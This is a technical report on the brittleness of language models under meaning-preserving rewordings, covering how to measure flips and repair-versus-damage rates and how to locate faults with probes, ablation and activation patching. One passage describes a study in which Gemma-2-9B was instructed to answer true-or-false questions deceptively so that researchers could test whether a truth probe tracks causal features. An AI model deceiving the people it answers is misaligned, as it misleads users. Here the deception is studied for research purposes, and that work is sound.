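# Targeted interventions on how language models process inputs, to make their performance less brittle

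## Brittle performance and the ways to change how a model processes an input

A large language model can solve an arithmetic word problem that contains "$5" and then fail the same problem when the text reads "5 dollars". Performance is brittle when it breaks down under changes like this, which leave the task and its correct answer the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school maths questions. Each model saw the original problems and versions with the characters' names swapped or the number formats rewritten. The models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, went from a right answer to a wrong one on 29% to 45% of the problems.

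A meaning-preserving change is a rewording, renaming or reformatting that does not alter the correct answer. A flip occurs when the model answers the original correctly but the changed version wrongly. Maths problems suit this kind of test because each has a single numerical answer, so a change in accuracy reflects fragility rather than disagreement about the correct answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) gives this reason for its choice of problems.

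The edits can be even smaller than "5 dollars". *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes an IBM tool for generating meaning-preserving changes, records multiple-choice science questions where a model's answer flips when the tool doubles a space. Rewording can also correct a model's answer. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) starts from questions that models got wrong. In one of them, Roger has 68 dollars, spends "47 bucks" on a game and wants to know how many 7-dollar toys he can still buy. Mistral-7B got this right after a rewrite changed "bucks" to "dollars" and broke up the long sentence.

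This report covers repairs that leave the question unchanged and change how the model processes it. They are narrower than training a bigger model on more data, which could also be a response to brittle performance.

### How a transformer gets from text to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Tran traces the effect of trivial edits to this first step, because the model operates on tokens rather than characters or meanings, and two wordings that seem identical to a reader can therefore reach it as different sequences. This explains how an edit can affect the answer, but not why a particular edit changes the answer to one question and not another. Tran makes no claim about which surface property causes the harm.

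The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter sibling. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: for each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and adds in a blend of what those positions hold, in proportion to the weights. The MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network in its own right) then transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe attention as mainly routing information and MLPs as often retrieving facts. If hₖ is the residual stream after layer k, and we leave out a normalisation step, each layer does this:

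h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Both lines only add, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP sublayers have contributed so far. This matters for repairs because someone with access to the model can delete one component's contribution, or add a vector of their own, and let the remaining layers run on the result.

An activation is the vector that a component outputs at one layer and one token position. The model computes new activations for every input, but its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for each possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

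Written steps can help because of that loop. A single run through the layers, known as a forward pass, has a fixed number of stages however long the problem is. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that depth can grow only when the model produces a token and feeds it back in. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer and can then read back, so a result that took all the layers to compute becomes available to the first layer of the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) similarly argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that any sufficiently long sequential reasoning has to pass through the written chain.

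The cleanest test by He and colleagues gives a model a list of shuffles of five objects and asks which single shuffle has the same effect as the whole list. Small transformers that learned to write the running result after each shuffle solved lists of every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. On competition mathematics, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy when their reasoning chains were erased. Some of that loss is unsurprising, since a finished chain often states the answer. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain.

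I would not lean on the depth argument too heavily for grade-school arithmetic, though.

The depth argument has limits for problems this small. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that a formal bound on what one pass can compute matters only for astronomically long inputs. Han and colleagues' prompt also told the models to solve the problem and put the answer after a marker. That left room for written working, but the flips still happened. A mistake in a written step also becomes input to everything after it, just as a correct result does.

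### Processing patterns

A processing pattern is a recurring way that a model's internal computation turns a kind of input into an answer. It resembles what Barez and colleagues call a mechanism, the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. But "processing pattern" is a looser term, because one can suspect a pattern from a model's errors before knowing which components carry it out.

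A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may, for example, identify John Lennon so late in its layers that too few remain to get from him to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) explains many such errors this way. A model may also mistake a plausible conclusion for a valid one. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of inferring that some students are professors from the premises that all students read and some readers are professors. An irrelevant association may also sway a comparison, as when a model associates 9.11 with a date and judges it larger than 9.8.

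A model that judges an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible will be right much of the time, because plausible conclusions often do follow from their premises. Suppressing this pattern can therefore remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. The pattern visibly fails only when a valid argument has an implausible conclusion or an invalid argument has a plausible one, which is a good reason to test models on implausible but valid arguments.

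### Missing knowledge and misprocessed inputs

Redirecting a model's computation helps only if the model already has the information needed to answer. If it never learned who performed "Imagine", it needs new training data or a document to consult. Redirection is more likely to help when the model has the information but mishandles the input. The two cases look alike from the outside because both produce a wrong answer.

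Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) give one of the clearer demonstrations of the difference in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They asked models which of two numbers was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to identify the larger number. It was right more than 90% of the time for all seven models.

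The gap was most extreme for Mistral-7B, whose answers were 50% accurate while a probe of its activations was 96% accurate. The model almost always named the second number, regardless of what the two numbers were. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. A probe trained on labelled data may also do some of the comparing itself. But the activations evidently contain a good deal of information about the sizes of the numbers, so a lack of information is a poor explanation for the model's chance-level accuracy.

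Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using only questions and answers. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In their terms, a model "encodes" a fact if it can usually produce the fact when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, or a question placed in that passage. It "knows" the fact only if it can usually answer all four questions covering two phrasings and both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without written reasoning, did not know roughly a quarter to a third of them.

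Some of that gap follows from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded with one success but as known only with four. The effect of letting models reason first is harder to explain this way. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not directly recall, and at most about 20% of those they did not encode. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports a compatible result from giving models the first token of the correct answer. This cue recovered about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also recover, against 27% to 34% of the rest. Giving models part of the answer is no use as a repair, but as a diagnostic it identifies largely the same failures as reasoning does.

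These recall failures differ somewhat from flips. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests for an effect of phrasing, and none was significant. The rarity of a fact and the direction of the question mattered much more. However, their tests compared overall distributions of scores, so flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version, so when a small model answers a factual question wrongly, it may well be because it never encoded the fact.

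A flip comes with some evidence of competence, because the model got the original right. But on a two-way choice, that first answer may have been luck. GSM8K is also an old public benchmark, so a model may have memorised a problem's exact wording along with its answer. In that case, failing the "5 dollars" version shows that the model never had the skill. Checking that the model also solves versions of the problem with different numbers is a sensible precaution before trying to repair anything.

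### Three families of intervention

The first family of interventions gets the model to write more or better reasoning steps. A user can ask for steps in the prompt, or correct a faulty step and have the model continue from there. Many commercial models also have a setting for reasoning before the answer. Calderon and colleagues switched it on and off in GPT-5 and Gemini-3, and used prompts to do the same with GPT-4.1 and Gemma3. These methods don't require access to the model's internals, but they use extra computation on every question, including those the model would have answered correctly straight away.

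Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. In the notation of Valentino and colleagues, if φ(x) is the activation for input x at a chosen layer and position, steering replaces it with

φ̃(x) = φ(x) + α · Δφ

where Δφ is the steering vector and the number α is the steering strength. A common way to get the vector is to subtract one average activation from another. Han and colleagues, for instance, averaged the difference between activations on original problems and on their reworded versions, hoping that adding it would push a "5 dollars" problem back towards the processing that "$5" receives. To do this, one has to be able to stop the model partway through its layers, read the activations and write new ones in. Researchers usually run an open-weight model on their own hardware for the purpose, though Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source platform, also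 lets visitors explore and steer the internals of models.

The third family acts on the model's components or weights. A researcher can disable an attention head or an MLP sublayer by setting its output to zero, which requires the same access as steering. Retraining or editing also requires permission to change the weights, and retraining requires the hardware to do it. Retraining can be limited to part of the model. In one experiment, Han and colleagues retrained only three layers of Llama-3-8B, about 8% of its parameters. A change to the weights applies to every later input unless someone reverses it, whereas an operator can turn steering off between questions.

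Papers use the word "steering" differently. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both the second and third families, while Han and colleagues and Valentino and colleagues use it only for adding vectors, which is the more common sense.

Barez and colleagues warn that even after researchers have identified a mechanism and confirmed its causal role, they may be unable to control the behaviour reliably, and that an intervention that works on one model may not transfer to another. Transfer matters because developers of closed models can steer and retrain their own systems, but most outside researchers can't. The published evidence therefore comes mostly from open-weight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Yuchi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got 94% of their number comparisons right, but without access to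 its activations they could not tell whether the errors on the other 6% came from missing information or from a failure to use it.

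## Measuring brittleness and counting what an intervention repairs and damages

A test for brittleness takes questions with known answers and pairs each with a second version meant to differ only on the surface. If the model's answer is marked right on one version and wrong on the other, the wording may be the cause. But the edit may also have changed what the question asks, the grading program may have missed a correct answer, or the model may get that question right only some of the time, however it is worded. Researchers who don't rule out these other causes may try to repair a failure that isn't there.

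### Building pairs that mean the same

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions of widely used benchmarks automatically. Their edits fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits add typos or stray spaces, split or merge words, or drop common words such as "of".
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds text around the question, such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal.
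- Paraphrasing has another model, GPT-4o, reword the question.

An edit counted as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stayed the same and the edit removed nothing needed to reach it. Three experts checked samples of the four riskiest word-level edits, and GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs of original and edited questions and found only five in which the edit had changed the question, for instance by breaking up a phrase like "greater than". However, the judges saw both versions side by side, while a tested model sees only the edited one. Garbled text is much easier to read next to the clean version, and the typo edit gave every word a 50% chance of a typo by default.

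*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, used a stricter filter for its paraphrases. It discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected on any criterion, and it selected paraphrases without considering the tested models' answers. Ignoring those answers matters because a researcher who keeps the paraphrases that models fail will find brittleness almost anywhere.

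Whether an edit preserves meaning also depends on the task. When Romanou and colleagues applied word-level edits to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 37% to 1%. Models copied errors from the edited text into their programs, for example by writing "numbe r" as a variable name. A stray space that would be harmless in a sentence can break a program, so it is debatable whether these edits left the task the same.

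The grading also needs checking. In *FAER* (2026), appending a formatting instruction to 64 problems changed a quarter of the model's answers. Accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points when one program extracted the answers and rose by 3.1 points when another did, though with so few problems neither change was distinguishable from zero.

Grading may also explain part of some of the largest drops in Brittlebench. On multiple-choice questions, models had to put the answer inside a tag, and the grader read only the tag. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 11%. Random guessing would score 20% to 25% on most of these questions, so many answers were probably missing or misplaced rather than wrong.

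*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes written instructions that were tuned for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and cut the score of a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, from 62.0% to 13.6%. With the instructions, GPT-5.6-sol filled the answer field with a worksheet, but the correct answer still appeared in 74% of its responses, compared with 77% without them. A misplaced answer can still be a failure for a user whose software reads only the answer field, but it needs a different repair than a wrong answer does.

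### Why one run of each version is not enough

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time in either wording. If each version is run once, the result will flip from right to wrong 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), and from wrong to right equally often. Counting flips in both directions is therefore a quick first check, since noise alone produces about as many of one as of the other.

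Researchers often set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always take its most probable token. This removes most, but not all, of the randomness. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran an unchanged Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters twice on the same 200 maths problems at temperature zero. The second run got 6 problems right that the first had got wrong, and got 9 wrong that the first had got right.

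The main cause was batching. A server processes requests in groups, and the grouping slightly alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change the token it picks when two are almost equally likely. When Xu and colleagues kept 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between runs, and 4 still changed when they sent requests one at a time.

To fix this, they drew 128 samples per problem and compared the share of right answers. They counted a problem as gained or lost only if that share clearly crossed one half. On the unchanged model, this reduced the 15 apparent changes to one. A brittleness test can do something similar with fewer samples by running both wordings several times and also comparing runs of the original wording with each other. The flip rate between those original runs is noise. The loss of 9 problems in 200 is a rate of 4.5%. Han and colleagues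 found rates of 29% to 45% on reworded maths problems, so 4.5% noise would explain little of their result.

Running the same prompt repeatedly does not show how a model handles other wordings. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions under 32 configurations, which varied the instructions, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It calculated how reliably a single configuration shows which questions are hard for a model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any model, and the lowest was 0.04. A list of the questions a model fails under one prompt therefore partly reflects the choice of prompt.

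### Separating hard questions from sensitivity to wording

Romanou and colleagues turn this idea into a score. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, D the question and P the wording. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part, item difficulty, measures how much the questions differ in their average result over all wordings. The second part, prompt sensitivity, measures how much the result varies between wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is prompt sensitivity divided by the total.

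Take four questions in four wordings each, which a model answers correctly 4, 2, 0 and 2 times:

| Question | Right answers out of 4 | Average | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model is right 8 times out of 16, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column averages 0.125, which is the part due to wording. The other 0.125 is the variance of the question averages (1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5). Half of the variance therefore comes from wording, so the brittleness score is 0.5.

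Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested, and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so any randomness between runs counts as sensitivity to wording, and they therefore describe the wording share as an upper bound. Harsher edits would also raise the share.

Because the score is a share of the variance, it can be high even when wording affects few questions. For example, a model might answer 96 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other four in half of the wordings. Its accuracy would be 98%, but its brittleness score would be 0.51, about the same as in the example above. Guessing also raises the score, because a lucky guess in one wording does not carry over to the next. MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the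 highest scores. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on these two, which leaves wording as the main source of differences. That is plausible for MMLU, but for GPQA, guessing by the smaller models seems at least as likely an explanation.

The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. For each model, the researchers took the most harmful edit in each of the four groups and averaged the four losses over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.58 percentage points, GPT-5 with minimal thinking lost 5.13 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.45. These are averages of worst cases, so a typical edit did less harm. The worst edit for Llama 3.1 8B was padding with quotation marks, which cut its accuracy from 43% to 22%. The worst for Claude Opus 4.5 was extra spaces, which lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points. Having Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing first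 made it only slightly more robust.

Paraphrases did less damage than typos. GPT-5 lost about 5 points on them, compared with 9 for typos, and no other model lost much more than 1 point. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2 to 3 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. If so, paraphrases by a language model will understate how brittle a model is with real users. The Llama result also shows that the published wording of a question has no special status and is not always the easiest.

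A single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure includes even swaps between two nearly tied models, some of which could result from random variation between runs. The average correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation but 0.63 after padding with line breaks. For an engineer choosing between two similar models, the prompt format could decide which one looks better.

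### How reliable the strongest models are

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025. The closest evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It has 136 families of prompts, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

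The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on four runs of all four prompts in a family, the average fell to 86%. Each prompt was run six times, and a family's score is the product, over its four prompts, of the chance that four randomly chosen runs are all correct. That chance is 100% if the model got all six runs right and one in three if it got one wrong, so a single mistake cuts the family's score by two thirds.

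Some of the fall occurs because small error rates compound. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Counting the best of four attempts at each prompt raised its accuracy only to 97.9%, although it solved at least one prompt in every family. Its remaining failures therefore look stable and specific to particular versions of tasks that it can otherwise do. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

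Not all of these failures are flips in the sense used here, because the variants keep the logic of the task but can have different answers. Failing one therefore does not show that wording alone was responsible. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, so the results overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure, so the problem has shrunk but still exists.

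### Repairs, damage and net change

An intervention can make a model less sensitive to wording but also less accurate. If the model in the four-question example started getting question 2 wrong in every wording, that question's variance across wordings would fall to zero. An evaluation therefore has to track which answers the intervention changes from wrong to right and which it changes from right to wrong.

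Let a be the model's accuracy before the intervention. The repair rate r is the share of previously wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate d is the share of previously right answers that become wrong. The intervention adds (1 − a)r to accuracy and takes away a·d, so

net change = (1 − a)r − a·d

*HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) derives the same formula using the terms "fix" and "break". At a = 0.80, a repair rate of 12% adds 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4 percentage points. A damage rate of 3% removes 0.80 × 0.03 = 2.4 points, which cancels the gain. On 1,000 questions, the intervention would repair 24 of the 200 wrong answers and damage 24 of the 800 right ones.

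The more accurate a model is, the less damage it takes to cancel a given repair rate. The break-even damage rate is r(1 − a)/a, where r is the repair rate and a is the model's accuracy before the intervention. For a 12% repair rate, this is 12% when accuracy is 50%, but only about 0.6% when accuracy is 95%. An intervention that helps a weak model can therefore easily harm a strong one, even if it repairs the same share of failures.

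Prakash and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that accepts images, on 340 true-or-false captions about where objects are. Telling the model to think step by step about the image and question cut its accuracy from 87.4% to 76.2%. The instruction damaged 15.5% of the right answers and, by the formula, must have repaired about 19% of the wrong ones. That is about 46 damaged answers and 8 repairs, although the repair rate would look respectable on its own.

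The researchers then replaced the single instruction with a choice of three corrections, based on how the model's answer responded to altered images and questions. Accuracy was now 87.6%, and only 2.7% of the right answers became wrong. That is about 9 answers repaired and 8 damaged, so nearly all of the improvement over the single instruction came from doing less damage. Over all 16 combinations of model and dataset, though, accuracy was highest with no intervention, at 76.6%, compared with 75.7% with the single instruction and 75.9% with the choice of three.

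Counting damage separately is an older idea. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) counted the answers that a language model newly got wrong after an update, even when the update was an overall improvement. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported both repair and damage rates for a method that restarts a model's written reasoning from a faulty step. On a word-sorting task, the method repaired 23.53% of the wrong answers and damaged 11.11% of the right ones. Only 15% of the answers in the test set were right to begin with, so accuracy rose by about 18 points. At the same rates, a model that started with 80% accuracy would lose about 4 points.

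The two rates must be calculated on the same set of questions as the accuracy a, which is easy to get wrong when an intervention acts on only some of the inputs. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), an intervention on Phi-3.5-mini, a small open-weight model, turned 52 right decisions wrong. That was 56% of the 93 right decisions exposed to the intervention, but 20% of all 264 right decisions. Both figures are correct, but only the second fits the formula if a is the accuracy on the full set. An intervention can also turn one wrong answer into another, which counts as neither repair nor damage, so a large number of changed answers doesn't imply a large number of repairs.

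An intervention that barely changes the overall score can still help on some problems. Jin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a set of written instructions distilled from past attempts at multiple-choice maths problems. Its score rose by 6.60 points on 53 problems and fell by 4.93 points on the other 71, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. If one could tell the two groups apart in advance, it would be better to use the instructions only on the first. However, the 53 problems shared a recurring correct option, so the gain may reflect a shortcut in the dataset rather than better mathematics.

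### Why testing only the failures cannot establish a gain

Testing an intervention only on questions that the model originally got wrong cannot reveal any damage. In such a sample a is zero, so the formula reduces to net change = r, which can never be negative. Even an intervention that ruined every answer the model previously got right would show a net change of zero or more.

The repair rate is also misleading, because some failures are due to chance. Suppose a model always solves 700 of 1,000 questions, solves 200 half of the time and never solves the remaining 100. A first run will give about 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and about half of the wrong ones will be on questions the model sometimes solves. If we run the model again without changing anything, about 50 of the 200 wrong answers will become right and about 50 of the 800 right answers will become wrong. An intervention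 that does nothing would therefore show a repair rate of about 25%, a damage rate of about 6.25% and no net change, so testing it only on the failures would make it look effective.

Giving the unmodified model the same number of fresh attempts solves this second problem. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studies a language model playing a game, restores the game to the point of a diagnosed error and samples ten continuations with a fix and ten without. Fresh attempts can do better than the intervention. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code-writing models did better when they started over than when they saw their failed program and tried to repair it. They produced a near-copy of the failed program in 33% to 68% of retries when they saw it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started over.

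Even with this control, d remains unknown, because a set of failures contains no right answers for the intervention to damage. Measuring d requires running the intervention on questions the model already gets right, in both the original and the changed wordings. At 80% accuracy, these outnumber the failures four to one, so a test on failures alone leaves out most of the questions.

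## Locating the processing that causes a failure

Once repeated runs have confirmed that a flip is real, researchers can look inside the model for the processing behind it. They can read off the prediction forming at each layer, or train a probe to detect what information the activations contain. Both methods only observe the model, so to get evidence about causes, researchers have to interfere with it by disabling a component or copying in activations from a successful run.

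Han and colleagues' experiments on reworded maths problems are a useful running example because the team used all of these methods except probing, and then attempted repairs. They built 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K, 341 with new names and 336 with rewritten numbers. Mistral-7B flipped on 45.1% of the pairs, Llama-3-8B on 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8%. Rewriting the numbers caused about twice as many flips as changing the names.

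### Reading intermediate predictions

A transformer's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix, W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step early. If hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, then

pₗ = softmax(W_U hₗ)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result approximates what the model would predict if it stopped at layer l. Running the original problem and the reworded one side by side shows the first layer at which their top predictions differ.

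In all three models, the predictions diverged earlier on average for flipped pairs than for stable ones (layer 9.1 versus 11.6 for Mistral, 13.0 versus 14.7 for Llama and 17.2 versus 19.5 for Qwen). But the two groups overlapped heavily. A randomly chosen flipped pair diverged earlier than a randomly chosen stable pair only 54% to 61% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Han and colleagues also counted how often the gap between the two predictions widens from one layer to the next. This raised the figure to 68% for Mistral and 59% for Llama but lowered it to 56% for Qwen.

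On Mistral's flipped pairs, the gap was about 1.7 times as large as on stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Han and colleagues interpret this as a small disturbance that cascades through the network. That may be right, but they measured the gap at the answer position, and a flipped pair has two different answers by definition, so a large gap at the last layer is to be expected anyway.

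Barez and colleagues point out a more general weakness of the lens, which is that it treats a middle layer as if it stored information in the last layer's format, when the formats may differ. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small transformation for each layer to match the decoded prediction to the model's final output as closely as possible. This gives cleaner predictions, but it can hide the intermediate steps that someone diagnosing a failure wants to see. The newer Jacobian lens instead estimates how a layer's activations tend to influence later outputs. It works best in the middle layers and decodes only one token at a time. None of these lenses shows that the model uses the decoded information, so the layer where two predictions diverge is only a place to start looking for the fault.

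### Probing for information

Researchers fit a probe to labelled activations from one layer and test it on held-out examples. As the earlier number comparisons showed, a probe can find the right answer in a model that gives the wrong one. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines only trials where a model picked the wrong value in a task with competing variables. A probe of the last layer still recovered the right value in 74% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

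*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced the usual way to check whether a probe is partly learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. The same kind of probe is trained on random labels, which it can only memorise. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so its high accuracy is little evidence of what the model represents.

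Even a highly selective probe may find information that the model never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

One way to find out whether the information matters is to remove it and see what happens. If w is the direction that the probe uses, then

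h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

is the activation with its component along w deleted. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this repeatedly to BERT, an early language model, and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's predictions depended on it. If nothing changes after the deletion, though, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

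In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe matter. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took an existing probe for truth. They then split the model's activations into 16,384 learned features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

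Deleting features that were high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe favoured changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. But even deleting the features that controlled the answer did not repair the failure. In one run, it pushed the model towards "false" regardless of the facts, changing 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy did not improve.

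Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's answer, so a failed probe does not rule a location out. In models that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping certain middle-layer activations between images changed the model's answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count from them.

### Disabling one component at a time

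Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative, most simply zeros, and letting the rest of the model run. Researchers usually ablate a component to see whether a correct behaviour gets worse, which would show that the model needed it. Some use the size of this effect to choose attention heads for steering. Han and colleagues instead looked for wrong answers that became right. For each model's first 60 flips, they disabled one attention or MLP sublayer at a time while the model solved the reworded problem. If disabling a sublayer corrected the answer, they concluded that the sublayer had contributed to the failure.

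For Mistral, disabling some attention sublayer restored the answer on 27 of the 60 problems, and disabling some MLP sublayer restored it on 21. For Qwen, the counts were 24 for attention and 29 for MLPs. For Llama, disabling some MLP sublayer restored the answer on 46 problems.

These counts are hard to interpret because the model had so many chances to recover on each problem. Suppose that disabling a sublayer only disturbs the model, and that any such disturbance restores the right answer 2% of the time. If the attempts at 32 layers were independent, at least one would succeed on 48% of the problems, which is roughly what happened with Mistral. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any ablation with the ablation of random components of the same size. Han and colleagues tried every sublayer, so the equivalent here would be a comparison with random disturbances as large as those that ablation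 causes, which they do not report.

Zeros are also a strange replacement. A component's output may never be near zero in normal use, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Later layers then receive an input unlike anything they met in training, and the model may fail, or recover, for that reason alone. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their zero-ablation may not reflect the model's natural causal structure. Researchers have several alternatives:

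- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another input, so the replacement is at least a value that the model really produces.
- Optimal ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes, uses a constant chosen to do as little harm as possible.

The choice of ablation method affects what the test measures. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the inputs and keep what the inputs share, such as general grammar. If every input is a maths problem about money, averaging removes the particular amounts but not the fact that the problem is about money. When a change in wording flips the model's answer, these methods are better suited to finding the cause than zeroing out the whole component,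 which also deletes the shared information.

Ablation can miss a component that matters in normal use, because the model's answer may stay the same without it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a component that has been removed.

### Patching in activations from a successful run

Activation patching replaces the blank of an ablation with the values from a run that went well. For a flip, the procedure is:

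1. Run the model on the original problem and save its activations.
2. Run it on the reworded problem and record the wrong answer.
3. Run the reworded problem again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and some chosen positions with the saved ones. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Check whether the right answer comes back, and repeat for other layers and positions.

Researchers often use a score in place of a simple yes or no. If M is some measure of the model's preference for the right answer, then

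recovery = (M_patched − M_reworded) / (M_original − M_reworded)

A value of 1 means the patch restored the full preference, and 0 means it had no effect. The score becomes erratic when the original and reworded runs barely differ, because the denominator is close to zero.

Patching can identify a location quite precisely. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, researchers corrupted the words "Space Needle" with noise so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored one activation at a time. The answer came back when they restored early MLP outputs at the position of the name, or later attention outputs at the end of the sentence. This suggests that the model retrieves the city at the name's position and then moves it to the end of the sentence to produce the answer.

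A patch can also succeed trivially. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if two inputs have the same length and we copy the activations at every position of a layer from one to the other, the model must predict the next token exactly as it did for the source input, because the later layers depend only on those activations. A successful patch is therefore evidence of where the failure arises only if the patch was small enough that it could have failed.

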